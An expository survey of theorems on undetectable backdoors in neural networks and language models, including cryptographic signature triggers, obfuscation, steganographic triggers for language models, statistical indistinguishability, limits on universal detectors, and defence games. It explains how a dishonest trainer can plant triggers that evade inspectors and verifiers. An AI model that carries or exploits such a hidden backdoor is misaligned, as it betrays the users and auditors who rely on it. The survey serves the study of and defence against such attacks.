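Several theorems show that certain backdoors escape every detector of a given type, so better detectors of that type will not catch them. How much each theorem matters depends on what it assumes about the inspector, the model and the attacker. The cryptographic theorems describe networks that an attacker can produce on purpose, whereas Σ₂ᴾ-completeness concerns the worst case. Wurm notes that neither kind of result implies the other.

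### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) began this line of research. It defines a backdoor as undetectable if no polynomial-time test can tell a model from an honest trainer apart from one from a dishonest trainer noticeably more often than by guessing. The two models may differ a great deal, as long as finding the difference takes too much computation, just as a large number can have prime factors that nobody can find in practice. Cryptographers call such models computationally indistinguishable.

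Their first theorem concerns black-box inspectors and applies to any model. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In effect, the trigger is a valid signature. An inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Much of modern cryptography rests on the assumption that nobody can do this. Examples of triggered inputs don't help an inspector find new ones. An operator who had logged a thousand triggered requests to a coding assistant could block those requests but could not work out another.

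White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, because an inspector with the weights might notice the signature check. The white-box theorem of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues covers only simple random-feature models, whose single hidden layer has random weights. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data and controls only the random numbers. No efficient inspector can detect the tampering, even with the weights and the training data, if a certain problem about finding hidden structure in noisy data is as hard as cryptographers believe.

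That backdoor is undetectable, but it gives the attacker no special power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for this construction, an outsider without the secret can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the backdoor provides.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to any training procedure, provided the supplier obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is very hard to understand. The theorem uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions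 apart.

In the paper's example, a bank buys a model for approving loans. The supplier could sell applicants a guaranteed approval by telling them which small details of their salary or address to change. The theorem is that if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, the supplier can plant such a backdoor so that no efficient test reveals it, even if the bank has the weights. Seeing successful applications also doesn't let anyone work out how to alter a new one. Obfuscation makes this possible by extending a guarantee against black-box inspectors, who can only query the model, to white-box inspectors, who can also read its weights.

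The theorem compares the backdoored network with an honest network that is also obfuscated. An honest supplier might obfuscate a network to protect trade secrets or private training data. But a buyer can refuse obfuscated networks, and the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary trained weights. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far too inefficient for practical use.

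To extend the result to language models, Kalavasis and colleagues assume access to a steganographic function, which conceals a message in ordinary-looking text. They need this assumption because a trigger for a loan model can be hidden in tiny changes to numbers, whereas any change to a token is visible. Under this assumption, they show that undetectable backdoors are possible for language models too. The trigger for a coding assistant could then be a normal request whose wording carries a hidden message, and no particular phrase would reveal it.

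### Undetectable even with unlimited computing

Under statistical indistinguishability, even an inspector with unlimited computing time cannot reliably tell a dishonest trainer's models from an honest trainer's. Computational indistinguishability does not guarantee this. Statistical indistinguishability requires the two trainers to produce models with nearly the same probability distribution. The total variation distance ε measures the difference between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. If an inspector is equally likely to receive either kind of model, no test can be right more than ½ + ε/2 of the time, which is 51% for ε = 0.02.

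In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result of this kind for deep feedforward networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer has fixed random weights and compresses n input numbers into a smaller number m.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

The backdoor doesn't force a chosen label. It is a secret pattern that the trainer can add to any input while leaving the output almost unchanged. Someone who controls a face-matching system this way could make two different images look alike to it. The theorem gives a distance of about √(m/n) between honest and backdoored models, including all their weights. It also measures the backdoor's strength, which is how much closer together the trainer can bring two outputs than any efficient outsider can. The strength is at least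 about

2^(n/m) / ( √(nm) · β )

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. Take n = 10,000 and m = 100, and leave out constant and logarithmic factors. The distance is then 0.1, so an inspector is right at most 55% of the time, while the trainer's advantage over outsiders is about 10²⁷/β.

The first half of the proof shows that the number of such patterns barely varies from one random first layer to another, so a layer with a planted pattern looks almost like any other. The other half shows why outsiders can't find a pattern. The later layers preserve distances, so anyone who found two inputs with nearly equal outputs would have found a weakness in the first layer. Doing that efficiently would solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers rely on to resist quantum computers.

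Nearly every honest network of this type therefore contains such patterns too. Exhaustive search would find them in both kinds of network, so the theorem rules out detecting whether the trainer knows one. For a buyer who counts any working trigger as a vulnerability, honest and backdoored networks are equally defective, but only a dishonest trainer can exploit the defect.

The guarantee is weaker than the cryptographic one in one respect, because a distance of 0.1 isn't negligible. An efficient test that sums the squares of the first layer's weights gains an advantage of about the order the theorem allows. That advantage is useless on a single model, but an inspector with about a hundred models from the same supplier, each with its own planted pattern, could probably detect the tampering by combining the results.

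The experiments are small. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on pictures of clothing and planted a backdoor in it. A simple classifier that used the honest network's output reached about 89% accuracy. The first layer compressed 784 numbers into 256, which makes √(m/n) 0.57, so an inspector could be right nearly 80% of the time without contradicting the theorem. In separate tests on single layers, the planted pattern produced an output hundreds of millions of times smaller than the smallest that three search algorithms could find. The statistical guarantee does not cover backdoors that strong, although Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could detect them. The theorem does not cover transformers. Its conditions also exclude an ordinary classifier, because the last layer compresses the network's internal values into a few labels.

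### No detector for every attacker

The cryptographic theorems assume that some problems are hard to compute. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit without that assumption, based on how little one can infer from a sample of data.

In this setting, a trainer collects N examples. In the clean case, all come from a distribution P₀. In the backdoored case, each example comes from the attacker's distribution P_b with probability γ and from P₀ otherwise. The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean examples, and must decide which case applies. Its error is the average of its false-alarm rate and its miss rate, so guessing gives ½. A detector is universal with error α if its error is at most α for every pair of P₀ and P_b whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. With β =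 0.001, the attacker's distribution hardly overlaps with the clean one, which should make detection easy.

The theorem covers even a detector that has the whole training set and knows P₀ exactly. Let K be the size of the alphabet, meaning the number of different examples that could possibly occur. If K is infinite and β is above zero, no universal detector does better than guessing. If K is finite and large, a universal detector with error α needs a training set of at least about

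N ≥ √( β · K · ln(1/(2α)) )

For α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, Pichler and colleagues calculate that MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, would need at least 10⁹⁴². A census dataset would need a billion records. The required size was attainable only for the smallest tables, such as a set of flower measurements that needed tens of examples. For texts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the same formula gives about 10²² examples.

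The proof resembles the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. The attacker draws examples from a long secret list that was chosen at random from the clean distribution. Until an entry is drawn twice, the poisoned data has the same statistics as clean data. With a list of a million entries, 100 draws contain a repeat about 0.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,200 draws to make a repeat more likely than not.

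A second theorem shows that universal detection is possible when the alphabet is small enough. A detector with error α exists whenever

α > 2K · exp( −2Nγ²(1 − β)² / K² )

The detector compares how often each example occurs in the training set with how often it should occur in clean data, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. If the attacker poisons 10% of the data, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, about 27,000 training examples are enough for an alphabet of 10, and about 3.8 million for an alphabet of 100. The two theorems are far apart, since the first requires N to grow like the square root of K and the second like its square. The positive result also assumes that the detector has the training data and knows P₀, so it does not help a buyer who has only the model. The negative result applies to that buyer too.

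The numbers for images are huge partly because the detector must work for every clean distribution. The alphabet for MNIST includes every possible arrangement of grey pixels, nearly all of which look like static, and the proof uses clean data spread evenly over all of them. Real digits are far more regular, and a detector may be able to use that regularity. Also, the detector's task is defined as deciding whether someone tampered with the training data, and the poisoned examples in the proof need not produce a working trigger.

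Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in particular settings. If the detector knows both P_b and P₀, it faces the standard problem of choosing between two known distributions, which enough data will usually settle. They conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker or the data. DeBackdoor and BAIT state such assumptions openly. But an attacker who learns of an assumption can design an attack that violates it, and the theorem shows that some attack will succeed against any fixed detector if the alphabet is large enough.

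### A game with a random trigger

There may be no efficient way to tell whether a model has a backdoor. An easier task is to decide whether a particular input triggers one. For the coding assistant, this would mean checking each request as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses functions that output 0 or 1 and belong to a known class F, such as all decision trees of a certain size.

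1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and has to decide which.

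The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more inputs along with their answers. The class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins with high probability against every attacker.

The trigger must be chosen at random after the attacker has fixed f. To see why, suppose each function in F answers 1 on a single special input and 0 on everything else. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f, they could make the trigger f's special input and give f* a different one, chosen at random. Whether given f or f*, the defender would then see a function with one special input and, almost always, some other input on which it answers 0. The defender could therefore only guess which function they had been given.

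Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so a defence that succeeds in the game, where the trigger is random, may not work against them. But a defender who loses when the trigger is random will still lose when the attacker chooses it.

For defenders with unlimited computing, the result depends on the VC dimension of F, which measures the class's flexibility as the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of answers. If the VC dimension is d, the defender's best chance of winning falls short of 1 by d × ε, up to a constant factor, but is never less than ½. The class is reliably defendable only if the backdoor changes far fewer than one input in d.

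The defender wins by predicting the function's answer on an input from its answers on other inputs, then comparing the prediction with the actual answer. With d = 10, a known learning method needs about 1,000 examples to predict a new answer with at most a 1% chance of error. If the backdoor changes the answer on one input in 100,000, those examples have about a 1% chance of including a changed answer. The prediction therefore usually matches the original function, and a mismatch with the actual answer suggests a trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote. Using more examples would improve each prediction but raise the chance that a changed answer spoils it.

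Christiano and colleagues prove that any class a computer can learn efficiently from examples is also efficiently defendable. The reverse is false, because some classes are easier to defend than to learn. The paper's natural example is decision trees, which classify an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about it. When all inputs are equally likely, defending a decision tree takes only as long as running it once.

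A tree with 1,000 endpoints shows why so little work is enough. Each endpoint that takes 20 or more questions to reach covers at most one input in a million, so at most about one random input in 1,000 needs that many questions. Suppose the backdoor changes the answers to at most one input in 2⁴⁰. Every input that reaches the same endpoint as the trigger in both the original tree and the backdoored tree gets a changed answer. This group can be that small only if the trigger's two paths together contain at least 40 questions. Because the trigger is random, its original path almost always has fewer than 20, so its backdoored path must have more than 20. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes 20 or more questions and be wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

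Here the defender examines how the function reached its answer and flags an unusually specialised route, without predicting anything. Mechanistic anomaly detection has the same aim for neural networks, whose structure is much harder to interpret than a tree's.

Christiano and colleagues show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable, meaning that no efficient monitor can protect every circuit in this class. The class is broad and includes any computation of manageable length. The proof combines indistinguishability obfuscation with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The key can be altered so that it no longer determines the output at one input, and obfuscation hides the change, so the defender can't tell whether the output at that input is the original one. An efficient monitor might still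 exist for a narrower class, such as networks produced by ordinary training.

### Backdoors that training has to learn

In all the cryptographic constructions, the attacker can do more than poison data. The attacker controls the random numbers, writes the function directly or obfuscates the result. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that attackers limited to labelling poisoned examples cannot get the same protection.

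Training on poisoned data is a form of learning. If an attacker labels 1,000 requests according to a secret condition, and the trained model then recognises new triggers correctly, the training procedure has learned the condition from those examples. A defender with 1,000 such examples could run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a condition that no efficient procedure can learn. A secret key doesn't change this, because the key can influence the weights only through the labels.

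Kaneko tested this on four instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the condition rose together. When the secret made the condition cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

This reply is narrower than its title suggests because it assumes the defender has a representative set of labelled examples that includes triggered requests. An operator might have such a set after an incident, but a buyer with a suspect model does not. Kaneko says the result concerns reconstructing the trigger condition and does not show how to detect a backdoor or find a first trigger. A three-token trigger phrase is easy to learn from examples but practically impossible to find by guessing.

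Attackers who supply finished models can do more than poison training data. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes the trigger condition directly into a model's weights. Bogdanov and colleagues cite two 2026 constructions for modern image classifiers. One has a computational guarantee of undetectability, and the other is supported mainly by experiments in which it survives several defences. The objection that undetectable backdoors exist only in artificial models is therefore weaker than it was in 2022, although no theorem yet covers a language model with ordinary, unobfuscated weights.

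### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to neutralise it, as a textbook method for correcting errors in simple functions shows. Suppose a program should multiply its input by 3 and return the remainder after division by 101, but someone has changed its answer for the input 20 from 60 to 0. A user who wants the answer for 20 picks a random number, say 45, and asks for the answers for 65 (20 + 45) and 45 instead. These are 94 and 34, and subtracting them gives the correct answer, 60. Each of the two inputs is random on its own, so there is only about a 2% chance that either is the changed one. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, though the user never learns whether 20 was a trigger.

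In 2024, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan developed this idea for backdoors. According to Christiano and colleagues, the defender in that work has only black-box access and must answer accurately on average, without deciding whether the input contains a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed efficient defenders for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. For functions dominated by a few simple wave-like components, the defender can produce an entire clean model. The 2022 paper also contains a removal result, which works much like randomised smoothing and assumes that the model is smooth.

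These methods don't contradict the theorems on undetectability, because the defender treats honest and backdoored models the same way and success doesn't reveal which kind the model was. But each method relies on a known mathematical structure, and nobody knows of a comparable one in the relation between a coding request and a good program. Yang and colleagues' defence for hardware code also suppresses a trigger's influence without reporting the trigger, but it has no such guarantee.

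### What the theorems mean for proofs and tests

A verifier is also a test, so the white-box theorems apply to it, although its proofs remain correct. Suppose an efficient, sound verifier checks whether obfuscated networks are stable under small changes to their inputs. It can never certify a network with the backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues, because small input changes activate that backdoor. If it certified 30% of honest obfuscated networks, a certificate would distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. The verifier must therefore return UNKNOWN for practically all honest obfuscated networks too.

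A statistical scanner can fail in a more dangerous way, by passing backdoored networks as often as honest ones.

| Result | Does it limit proofs from the weights? | Does it limit statistical tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, any model | No | Yes, if they use only queries |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, random features | Yes, if efficient | Yes, if efficient |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, obfuscated networks | Yes, if efficient | Yes, if efficient |
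| Bogdanov and colleagues, random first layer | Yes, even with unlimited computing | Yes, even with unlimited computing |
| Pichler and colleagues | No, because it concerns tampering with data, not triggers | Yes, if they assume nothing about the attacker |
| Christiano and colleagues, circuits | Yes, for efficient checks of single inputs | Yes, for efficient checks of single inputs |

The white-box limits apply to an inspector who has only the finished model to examine. Provenance checks can supply further evidence, but replaying the training would not expose backdoors planted through the random numbers. A dishonest trainer could choose numbers that plant a backdoor and then declare them, and the auditor would reproduce the same weights exactly. To prevent this, the random numbers would have to come from a source the trainer doesn't control.
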